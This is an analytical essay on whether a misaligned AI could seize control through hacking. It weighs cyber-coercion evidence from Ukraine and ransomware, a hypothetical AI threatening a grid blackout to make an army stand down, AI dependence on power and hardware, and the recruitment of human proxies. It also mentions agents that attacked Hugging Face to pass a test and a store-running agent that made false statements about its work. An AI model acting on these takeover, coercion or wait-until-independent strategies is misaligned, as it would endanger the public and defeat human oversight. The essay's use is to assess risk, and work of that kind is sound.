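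This is good evidence about ordinary wartime hacking, but much weaker evidence about what a rare and very damaging attack could do, because most of the attacks were low-level, such as knocking websites offline. The study also looked for changes over days and weeks, so it would have missed a slow loss of will. For the later, full-scale war, the only evidence is a count of attacks. Anticoruptie.md's *Cyber Aspects of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports that the CyberPeace Institute had documented over 650 pro-Russian attacks by mid-2025, none of them decisive on the battlefield.

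Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness counted concessions instead. Comment Central's review of their book *Cyber Strategy* quotes the main result, that 5.7% of 192 episodes between rival states (about 11) produced an observable concession. The reviewer finds this framing misleading. It would be a mistake to treat 5.7% as the success rate of threats, because the episodes include espionage, and a spy who copies a document unnoticed has succeeded without any concession. However, Valeriano (2018), in a summary of the project also titled *Cyber Strategy*, says that disruption and degradation (damaging what the rival can do) usually fail to win concessions as well.

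The exceptions fit Gartzke's account. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary of an earlier paper by the three researchers, covering 2000 to 2014, the rare concessions usually followed American operations, often degradation. A rival that concedes to the United States also has other forms of American power to consider, and there are too few cases to tell how much the hacking contributed.

A commentary in War on the Rocks draws a lesson more encouraging for attackers from the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. It argues that cyber coercion can succeed by imposing costs and destabilising the target's leadership, and recommends using it against a weaker opponent. After hackers leaked Sony's files and somebody threatened cinemas with violence, Sony cancelled the release of a comedy about North Korea's leader, but it released the film about a week later.

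In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer argues that the results fall so far short of the fears because attackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from starting an operation to its effects. Intensity combines how badly the attack harms each target with how many targets it hits. Control means command of the hacked system and of the effects that follow, which is far narrower than control over people. Hackers depend on staying hidden inside systems that someone else designed and can change, so gaining more of one tends to mean losing some of the other two.

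He tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine that he attributes to groups sponsored by Russia:

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disrupted the commission's computers | Working again within 20 hours, before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Blackout for 230,000 people | Power back within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Only part of the intended disruption | Over within 75 minutes |
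| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on a very large scale | Lasting losses, and damage the attackers had not intended |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Small disruption | No notable consequences |

Maschmeyer judges that only NotPetya significantly affected the balance of power. It was also the operation its makers controlled least.

The attack on Ukraine's power grid on December 23, 2015 was the first cyberattack publicly acknowledged to have caused a power cut. The hackers spent about five months getting from the power companies' office networks to the control systems, and another fourteen months learning to operate them. They then disconnected about thirty substations in the west of the country. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. The outage affected less than 1% of the population and cut the country's daily energy consumption by about 0.015%.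 Maschmeyer found no Ukrainian newspaper that put it on the front page.

In a much bigger outage, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed just after midday on April 28, 2025, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. The cause was a technical failure, not an attack. Trains stopped, and card payments and phone networks failed across both countries. By the next morning the operators had restored nearly all the supply. Throughout the blackout, each country's police and armed forces kept taking orders from its government.

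Both cases ended quickly partly because the equipment was intact. An attack that destroyed large transformers could leave areas without power for months, and we can't infer from either case how people would behave by then. But even in a longer blackout, people would have no reason to obey the attacker unless the attacker could also offer to end it.

### Why ransomware works

Criminals use disruption to coerce their victims. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key, and it earns its users hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, shut its pipeline after a ransomware attack and paid the attackers about $4.4 million. The attackers had no army and coerced the company through disruption over a network.

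Ransomware works because it meets Schelling's conditions unusually well. The harm has already begun, so victims know the gang can inflict it. The demand is specific, with a stated sum and an address to send it to. Gangs that want future victims to pay have a reason to hand over working keys, and victims can find out whether a gang has done so before. Suppose a company thinks it has a 95% chance of losing $20 million if it refuses to pay and a 15% chance if it pays. Paying then reduces its expected loss by (0.95 − 0.15) × $20 million, or $16 million, which is four times a ransom of $4 million.

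NotPetya was the most destructive of the five operations, but it was useless for coercion because one condition was missing. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Hackers, bots and algorithms*, it looked like ransomware and demanded payment in bitcoin, but its real purpose was to destroy data. Paying couldn't bring the files back, so *q* in the formula was as high as *p*, and victims had no reason to pay once they understood this.

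Forcing people to submit to rule is much harder than forcing them to make a payment. A payment is one act by one organisation, and a ransomware gang can see within minutes whether it has arrived. After that, the gang needs nothing more from the victim. Ruling people means getting them to do a long series of things, many of which nobody can specify beforehand, and checking each one. The gang that stopped Colonial's pipeline had no say in where the fuel went afterwards, and American investigators recovered about half of the ransom within weeks.

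Demands also differ in what the victim gives up. A company that pays a ransom is poorer, but just as able to resist the next demand. A government that hands over its army or its courts loses the means to refuse later demands, so it should expect more of them and take them into account when deciding whether to meet the first.

### A demand that an army stand down

Suppose a misaligned AI has hidden access to the systems that run a country's power grid. It tells the defence minister that it will cut power to the whole country for a week unless the army stays in its barracks.

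The minister first has to decide whether to believe the threat. Ministries receive plenty of threats, so the AI probably has to demonstrate its ability, say by blacking out one city for an hour, but then the engineers know where to look. The minister must also believe that the AI would carry out the threat. Schelling says in *The Art of Commitment* that making threats to fight abroad believable takes intentions as well as military capability, and that the intentions have to be communicated persuasively. The minister has no record of this AI's past conduct and may wonder whether it would cut off a grid that its own computers might need.

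Gartzke points out that anonymity makes an attacker hard to punish but also hard to obey: "How does one surrender to no one in particular?" Several groups might claim responsibility for the blackout, and the minister would have to guess which of them could call off the next one. If the AI says what it is, the state and the company that built it will start looking for it, and the company may be able to find the machines it runs on and stop them. The AI could instead pretend to be a foreign government, but a foreign government that wants the army in barracks is presumably about to invade, and the natural response to that is to mobilise.

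If the minister agrees to a stand-down anyway, the AI could watch roads and barracks through phones, cameras and satellite images, and would notice a division on the move. It would find it much harder to know what was happening inside a hangar. Steckler puts the American forces at over 2 million troops, with roughly 750 bases abroad in about 80 countries and territories, and says that their equipment is generally kept off the internet. A stand-down also leaves the army intact. The AI would do better to demand that the army disarm, but someone would then have to collect the tanks.

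The government can also reverse its concessions later. Its best course is to comply visibly while its engineers search the grid, prepare for manual operation and disconnect what they can from the network, which weakens the threat each day. Schelling observed that the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve, but a hacker's access is poorly suited to this because the defenders may close it at any time without knowing it.

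To put invented numbers on the minister's choice too, suppose a week's blackout would do $50 billion of damage, counting lives as well as money. The minister thinks there is an 80% chance of a blackout after refusing and a 50% chance after complying, because an AI that gets its way once is likely to make a second demand. Complying therefore reduces the expected damage by (0.8 − 0.5) × $50 billion, or $15 billion. Few governments would leave their country undefended for that reduction.

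Most of Gartzke's objections would not apply if the AI had a weapon that stayed dangerous after everyone knew about it, such as a nuclear arsenal, which Steckler includes in one of his three routes. The difficulty would then be getting the weapon.

A brief stand-down might also be enough for an AI with forces ready to take advantage of it. Coup plotters need the army to stay out of the way for hours rather than years. If armed supporters or an allied state were waiting, they could seize control during the blackout. Without them, the AI would have kept the army inactive for a while but would still have nobody to carry out its orders.

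### Attacks at a scale no state has managed

Everything so far concerns human hackers, so someone who expects a takeover can fairly object that it may not apply to AI. Kostyuk and Zhukov interviewed 14 participants and experts about why cyber coercion had failed in Ukraine, and the explanations included too little money and staff, poor coordination between hackers and the government, and a lack of serious effort. Many capable AI agents working together might have none of these problems. They could prepare thousands of attacks at once and find a new way in as soon as defenders closed an old one.

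Experts disagree about whether Maschmeyer's trade-off would survive this. Healey (2022) objected that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the trade-off applies to any operation that relies on secret exploitation, and that such operations tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. Seizing a country would be an extremely important goal, but it might not be urgent for an AI that could wait.

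Neslony (2026), in *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is*, accepts that the trade-off describes how US Cyber Command has worked, but attributes it to how the command was organised. Most of its roughly 6,200 people, in 135 teams, can use only tools that others built in advance. A few dozen elite operators can write and adapt tools during an operation, and he says that only they consistently achieve speed, intensity and control together. He proposes encoding their methods in AI agents. Neslony spent more than 20 years in this work, and he is arguing for a reform rather than reporting a measurement. The Zero Energy result is consistent with his view, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished that range in less than a day. However, that result is for a company network, and the hackers who blacked out western Ukraine in 2015 spent most of their 19 months on the parts specific to power grids.

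An attacker who prepared faster could keep the power off for more of the time. By a rough calculation, one six-hour blackout after 19 months of preparation cuts power for about 0.04% of the time. If preparation took one day and the attacker started again after each repair, the power would be off for 6 hours in every 30, or 20% of the time. Gartzke's point that the damage is temporary would then apply to each attack but not to the campaign as a whole.

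This assumes that the defenders never learn, which is unlikely. After the second or third blackout they would run more of the grid by hand, as the Ukrainians did, because hackers can't operate a switch that only a person can throw. They would presumably also have AI systems looking for flaws. But manual operation takes staff whom many modern grids no longer employ, and it doesn't help banks. I expect a swarm of this kind would make life in a rich country miserable for a long time, so sceptics can't rely on quick repairs here.

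Scale also helps with coercion. A minister who has watched a swarm find ten ways into the grid will believe it can find an eleventh, so the swarm can demonstrate one attack and still threaten another. If it attacked twenty countries and reliably spared those that did as it asked, it would build the kind of reputation that ransomware gangs have, and *q* would fall. Sceptics can't answer this well with the evidence from Ukraine, because no state has ever tried it. Such a swarm might well collect tribute, or get governments to drop a law or leave a data centre alone.

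An AI that could extract tribute by threatening attacks would find it harder to take control of a country. Further attacks would not help it check whether an official who claims to be obeying really is, and they would not give it any tanks. They would also reduce the production that control depends on. An AI that wanted a country's factories to work for it could not keep their power off for a fifth of the time, and as soon as it stopped, the factories would be back in the hands of people with good reason to disconnect them.

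### Which kinds of disempowerment need control?

Humanity might lose its future even if no AI runs anything. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems gain a great deal of power, and distinguishes three things this could do to people. Domination is illegitimate power to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation takes away their ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer has a say in the decisions that shape civilisation.

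Domination needs obedience. Bales adds that an AI would have a motive to dominate people only within a certain range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI couldn't impose its will, and a much stronger one would get little from human labour and have little to fear from human anger. An AI that can hack but has no machines to work for it needs human labour badly, but the evidence above suggests it would be poorly placed to force people to work. Bales thinks trade might serve an AI better than force anyway, because force invites people to retaliate, using whatever AI systems they still have.

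Disenfranchisement, as Bales describes it, requires control of resources and production, but not necessarily of people. In one of his examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and decide what becomes of it. Nobody on Earth has to obey them. An AI still couldn't bring about this outcome by hacking alone, because people or machines would have to build the spacecraft.

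Incapacitation does not require control. Bales's example is an AI that takes the resources people live on, but a swarm that kept a continent's power, water and payment systems from working would have much the same effect, whether or not it had any use for the result. Chin and colleagues make the general point that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI gaining it. By the definition used here, this would be an AI takeover only if some AI ended up with lasting power. People could rebuild if the attacks stopped, so the swarm would have to keep attacking for years, using computers that also need electricity, cooling and repair.

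## An AI's dependence on the systems it would disrupt

An AI needs electricity, cooling and repair, and the sceptics' second premise is that an AI that can only hack cannot supply these itself. If it broke too much of the economy, it might shut itself down. This risk depends on how close it is to *self-sufficiency*, the ability of AI systems to maintain their power, hardware and supplies without human work.

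Cotra set out a more demanding version in January 2026. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first it would need robots to repair power stations and the buildings that house its chips. Later it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres to put them in. The test also depends on what people have installed. An AI capable of running a power station could still lose power if people were running all the stations when they died.

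Today's AI systems are far from passing this test. In a later article for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy has always meant losing all its output. She calls the first exception "adequacy", the point at which machines left alone can just barely keep producing. The sector that matters for takeover arguments is AI production, which includes chip factories, the companies that equip them, and power stations.

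### What a data centre can do without, and for how long

The parts of this chain would fail at very different speeds. These are rough figures for a large data centre that loses one thing while everything else still works:

| What goes missing | How long computing continues | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes | Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and slow down or switch off to protect themselves |
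| Grid electricity | Hours to a few days | Batteries last for minutes, then diesel generators run until the fuel on site is gone |
| Grid and power-station staff | Days, perhaps weeks | Fuel runs short, faults disconnect lines and nobody restores them |
| Data-centre technicians | Months to years | Broken machines pile up, and software works around them for a while |
| Chip factories and their suppliers | Years | No replacements arrive for chips that fail |

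An AI that blacked out a country would endanger its own computers there long before it ran short of chips. Copies running abroad would survive, but a takeover would presumably require attacking many countries at once, which might leave the AI nowhere safe to run its copies.

An AI would need the technicians less urgently, because software already does part of their job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of building a language model, describes 466 interruptions to training in 54 days. Automation handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. But software can only route work around a broken machine; it can't repair it. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience with its AI clusters, where 2–5% of the hardware failed each month and many of the failures needed a repair by the vendor. At those rates, without repairs, between 5% and 30% of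 the hardware would still be working after five years.

### How fast the chips would fail

Meta's figures allow a separate estimate for the chips alone. Its cluster had 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing). Over the 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted the training 148 times and faults in their attached memory interrupted it 72 times. If each of these 220 faults had permanently disabled a GPU, 1.34% of the fleet would have been lost in 54 days, or about 9.1% a year. If that rate stays constant and nobody replaces any GPUs, the share still working after *t* years is e^(−0.091*t*).

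Newer data from Meta look better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a recurring training job with about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The same two kinds of fault caused about 30% of these interruptions, which comes to faults in about 3% of GPUs a year, assuming eight GPUs to a server. Hardware problems of all kinds caused 78% of the interruptions, and for a pessimistic estimate, one can assume that each of them put a whole server out of use permanently.

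| Assumption | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and memory faults kill one GPU each, at the rate in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 91% | 76% | 64% |
| GPU and memory faults kill one GPU each, at the rate in Salpekar and colleagues | 97% | 91% | 85% |
| Every hardware fault kills a whole server, at the rate in Salpekar and colleagues | 52% | 14% | 4% |

The bottom row is too harsh, because many faults clear when someone restarts the program. A restart on the same hardware was enough for 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and for 73% in a study of 256 GPUs, according to figures cited in *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026). *DumpsterCluster* (2026) followed 128 second-hand GPUs for a year and counted 58 incidents. Only eight required new hardware, and only one of those needed a new GPU.

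However, the other seven were five ordinary processors and two network cards, and a GPU is useless if the server around it is dead. The top two rows leave this out, so they are too generous. They also assume that old chips fail no more often than new ones, which is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports an unnamed Google architect's estimate that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. The software engineer Sean Goedecke collects evidence against this estimate. His examples include Google's claim that it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. The head of Amazon's cloud business also said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

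*SSH-Net* (2026) analyses a longer record, covering 19,319 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer over nearly seven years. In that time, 4,220 of them (22%) had at least one serious failure, or about 3.5% a year if every GPU was in service throughout. The true rate was probably higher because many GPUs were probably in service for less time, though some of the failures were memory errors that may not have ruined the chip.

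Which row is right makes little difference to takeover arguments. In the worst case, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would still have about 3,800 working after five years, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The AI could also keep some chips switched off as spares. Chip decay would reduce the number of copies and make it very hard to train successors, but the AI could keep running for years. Its dependence on the electricity supply is a much better argument that it can't survive without people.

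### The RAND study's condition

The RAND study of May 2025 concluded that an AI would have to overcome this dependence to cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, leaving aside whether it would want to. Breakthrough Journal criticised the study for its inconsistent assumptions about secret factories.

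In the nuclear scenario, the team assumed the AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They concluded that people are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all the usable farmland. Disease was harder to rule out. Even a pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought engineered diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. In the climate scenario, carbon dioxide would not be enough. The AI would need a few hundred million tonnes of more potent greenhouse gases, which is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year.

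The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's list of what an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so;
- the ability to work through key physical systems that computers control;
- the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers";
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection.

The third requirement matters most in the disease scenario. Somebody has to find the survivors, and by then, according to the study, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The harm builds up more slowly in the climate scenario. An AI would need workers to keep a large chemical industry running for years, but it might also have decades to replace them. The study acknowledges that it's unclear how AI would be instrumental in any of this.

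Breakthrough Journal also objects that extinction is the wrong standard, because a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions of people is intolerable even if it leaves survivors. This is right for policy. It also affects the argument about dependence, since such a war would probably destroy much of the industry that AI depends on. A misaligned AI would therefore have some reason to avoid catastrophes well short of extinction.

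Some people who expect a takeover reply that RAND left out the most important case. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once humanity has lost control it will probably never get it back, so an AI would have no need to hurry. It could keep people at work for as long as it needed them. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly rule the world while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. But this reply applies only to an AI that already has control, which a hacker with no supplies would first have to get.

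### Could a few machines rebuild?

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, takes the danger of extinction seriously. But in December 2026 he conceded on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that if an AI killed all humans immediately and without a plan, the power plants would stop, the data centres would turn off and the AI would "die" too. He thinks self-replicating molecular machines could prevent this by forming their own industrial base, but he describes them as technology for the year 10,000 rather than 2500, and possibly physically impossible.

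Others think that ordinary equipment would be enough. In comments under an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, an advocate of this view imagined that everyone on Earth had died. One AI survives, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, on a single chip connected to a solar panel. It remotely operates two robots, which search houses and data centres for more chips and panels and build more robots from scrap. Each new pair of chip and panel can run another copy of the AI. Solar cells can last 30 years, and robots that students have built for $20,000 can already do housework. Much later, the AIs make new chips with a method that needs simpler machines but is far too slow for today's market, so they fill enormous warehouses with those machines.

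The sceptic in the exchange replied that chips and robots depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it, and that power grids would collapse within days. If AIs had not automated the economy beforehand, the sceptic expected rebuilding to take at least 300 to 3,000 years. The advocate pointed out that the solar panel was there so that the AI would not need a grid. The sceptic had missed this, and agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

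The figure of weeks or months thus applied mainly to generators, and the evidence on GPUs suggests that the chip would last years longer. A solar-powered system would still need upkeep. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a plan for solar-powered computing in space, budgets for robot repair work and replacement parts every year, although orbit is harsher on hardware than a garage. The advocate's scenario also assumes that an AI of von Neumann's ability fits on about one chip.

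The robots are more likely to fail than the chip. Suppose each of the two breaks down at random, once a week on average, and the other takes a day on average to repair it. Each time one breaks, there is a one-in-eight chance that the other fails before finishing the repair, and then neither can fix the other. With these invented numbers, both robots will be broken after 35 days on average, unless they have built a third by then. If each robot breaks down once a month, the average rises to about 16 months, and if each breaks down once a year, it rises to more than 180 years. So "weeks or months" is about right only if the robots break down often.

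In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how sturdy robots will be. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, sees a big gap between a prototype that needs repair after a few days and a human body that can work for decades. Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their software, which better AI would improve. Either way, two robots are a poor basis for rebuilding, and an AI that planned ahead would want hundreds in different places.

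The advocate's AI would need to have acquired its panel, chip and two pairs of hands before the disaster, so it isn't a counterexample to the second premise. The example does show that the equipment an AI must own to survive may be much smaller than a whole economy.

### Ways around the dependence

An AI that did not care whether it survived would not be deterred by its dependence on the systems it would disrupt. Alexander mentions this possibility but thinks it would require very strange goals. That may be true of an AI with long-term plans, since nearly any such plan goes better if the AI is still there to carry it out. But an AI with ordinary short-term goals might not care about surviving. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and their scores would have been the same if the data centre had closed the following month. It is hard to explain, though, why such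 an AI would try to kill everyone. A person who wanted to do that could use the AI as a tool, but then the AI would not be the one seeking power.

Also, an AI indifferent to its own survival would have no motive to keep the machines running, but it would still need them to take control. If RAND is right that causing extinction requires further work after society collapses, an AI that let its own power fail would probably leave survivors. It could still cause the worst disaster in history, but it would not have taken over, because it would have no power over anyone once it stopped running.

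An AI might instead avoid attacking its own supplies. This looks feasible for a few weeks, because some data centres have their own gas turbines, and an attacker could leave those sites and their pipelines alone while it cut power elsewhere. But if most of a country is without power and a few data centres are still running, engineers will soon ask why, and they can shut a valve or cut a cable by hand.

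To keep running for several years, the AI would have to spare much more. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy. Lee gave the example of a mine in Chile where, even if machines do 99% of the work, someone has to be on site for the other 1%. The same is true of work on telephone poles and in crawl spaces around the world. Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain existing AI systems, and Lee agreed. Those people also need food, hospitals and wages they can spend. An AI that spared all of this would have very little left to attack, so it could threaten much less damage than stories about hacking describe.

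Live Science suggests that a real superintelligence would see that destroying its industrial support would defeat its own purposes. That is a good reason to doubt that such an AI would attack early, but it is less reassuring about a later attack, because the same understanding would lead a misaligned AI to behave well and wait until machines do the maintenance.

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how long that wait would be. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Lee's case rests partly on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart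 the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this kind of work because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by trial and error.

Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they start from 10,000 and double production every year, they will have made about 20 million in total after ten more years, roughly the size of the workforce that Cotra thinks AI needs now. Production could grow that fast for that long, but that is close to the best case, and all 20 million would be available only if the early robots still worked at the end. Specialised machines could reduce the number needed. On these figures, Lee's forecast for full independence looks more plausible than Cotra's, unless AI finds a way to become independent without ordinary robots, which Cotra also considers possible.

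An AI might be able to take over before it is fully independent. Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people applies to the present, and the number will fall as companies automate more of the work. Lee doubts that it will fall to the thousands soon, because the remaining jobs are spread so widely. Cotra argues that if it did, a small number of people whom an AI had coerced, or who wanted to help it, would become very important.

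## Human proxies

A *human proxy* is a person who carries out physical or institutional acts for an AI, perhaps unknowingly or unwillingly. One of the main replies to the sceptics is that an AI without a body can act through human proxies.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes how AIs might use human allies. In his scenario, most of the AIs' servers are in a few places, which people could attack or shut down once they understood the danger. The AIs therefore need an "AI headquarters", a site where they can run servers, do research and build equipment without interference. They win human allies through promises, deception or threats. Some of the promises might be sincere, since the AIs may expect to end up in charge and intend to treat their friends well. The allies rent servers and buy property in their own names, which makes it hard for the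 authorities to notice the danger. Karnofsky adds that threats might also work on political leaders, or on the heads of companies that run many AIs.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar step in 2023 while trying to find out what people who doubt takeover are doubting. In a series of Twitter polls, he described a deliberately unimaginative plan. A hostile superintelligence on the internet invents no new technology and doesn't improve itself. It makes money, gets people to do things for money or other reasons, prevents rival superintelligences from existing, builds up power, has its people take control, automates the infrastructure and kills everyone. Mowshowitz thinks it absurd to object that something on the internet can't physically kill anybody, since it can hire somebody who can. His respondents had little doubt about the hiring. They were split on whether the AI could prevent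 rivals (43.7% thought so and 48.6% didn't), and 34.1% favoured the AI to succeed in the plan as a whole, while 49.1% did not.

In the plan, people start by doing jobs for pay, and a few steps later the AI's people take control of countries. The plan barely addresses this change, though many people who would deliver a parcel for a stranger would not join a stranger's coup.

### Four grades of service

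It helps to separate four kinds of service that a person might give an AI, in roughly increasing order of what the AI gets out of them:

- A paid errand is a single task. The person needn't know who the client is, and the relationship ends with the payment.
- Steady employment means following instructions for months or years, normally within the law. An employee who dislikes the instructions can quit.
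- Allegiance under risk means continuing to obey when this could cost the person their liberty or their life, or when the other side offers a better deal.
- The use of an office means that someone with authority, such as a general or a minister, exercises it as the AI wishes. Their subordinates obey the office and may never learn that an AI is involved.

Any government relies mostly on people who work for wages. Power-station engineers, tax clerks and train drivers generally keep going to work after a coup, because they need the money and their daily instructions hardly change. An AI ruler therefore wouldn't need millions of devoted followers. But it would have to keep control against opposition, and employees tend to stay at home when the opposition starts shooting. Somebody has to arrest opponents and guard the data centres, even while armed people try to stop them. Unless machines do the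 fighting, the AI would need at least some armed people to stay loyal when they are in danger.

An office can replace that allegiance only up to a point. In August 1991 the Soviet Union's vice-president, defence minister, interior minister and head of the KGB tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They held nearly every office a coup could need and had tanks in Moscow, but key units would not storm the building where the resistance had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Subordinates carry out routine orders because of the office they come from, but start to question orders that are strange or dangerous. An AI acting through a general could therefore get many routine orders carried out and still be refused when it gave the order it most needed obeyed.

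### Errands and jobs

AI agents have hired people for errands since early 2026. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a website, launched on February 1, where people list their skills and hourly rates and AI agents hire them to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. According to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, the site has carried more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to bring more.

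The number of advertisements probably exaggerates how much work there is. For Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for jobs on the site and earned nothing. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) makes the more lasting point that a marketplace like this one, which software can use directly, removes much of the difficulty of finding accomplices. Attackers who need something done in the physical world have had to find them through slow channels such as personal contacts, which limited how many they could use and how fast.

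AI agents have also hired people for steady jobs. Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses as an experiment, opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, and that it posted jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop had two full-time workers. It also describes a café where the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the résumés, held telephone interviews and made the job offers, all without human help.

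Luna was a poor manager that got the staff schedules wrong and placed large orders the shop didn't need. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done, watched the employees, and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. These are failures of competence that better models may well avoid.

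Luna's authority over the staff also came from people. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay and legal protection, so a worker who follows Luna's instructions is trusting an ordinary company. The shop's first dismissal shows how much the company still decided. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* describes an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs asked Luna to review the case, and Luna suggested a formal warning. It recommended ending the contract only after the company gave it further guidance.

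An AI hiding from the authorities would have no company like Andon Labs supporting it. But a human ally could set one up, as Karnofsky envisions, and the staff of a shop or warehouse would notice no difference. So a present-day AI could plausibly employ people who don't know what they are working for. The ally who owns the company would be harder to recruit, because that person has to know something about the arrangement and has more to lose.

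### What the persuasion experiments measured

In 2022 Fodor doubted that an AI would be any good at winning such people over. He saw no reason why general problem-solving ability should bring social skill with it, and pointed out that humans acquire social skill over years of dealing with other humans. One reader replied that future AIs would learn it by reading the whole internet and chatting with millions of people.

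The reader was right, at least about written conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with the change in a control group that had chatted about a non-political topic.

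AI was more persuasive than every group of people it was compared with. Its effect was 8.2 points larger than that of ordinary online workers and 5.6 points larger than that of the best performers in a persuasion tournament. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, and paid them to prepare. AI's effect was still 4.6 points larger than theirs. In a later experiment, it was 5.9 points larger than that of professional canvassers. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments was higher than the average for AI.

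In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years.

For allegiance, how long persuasion lasts matters more than how large its effect is at first. The same researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. Participants had only one short conversation, whereas an AI that wanted a follower could talk to that person every day. But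 a follower's allegiance has to last while friends, newspapers and the police argue for the other side, and most of the change in these opinions had disappeared within a year.

The AI won by producing more arguments in the time available. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across the groups, the average number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion very well, and counting only the accurate claims predicted it less well. It is not obvious that producing more arguments would also persuade somebody to risk prison.

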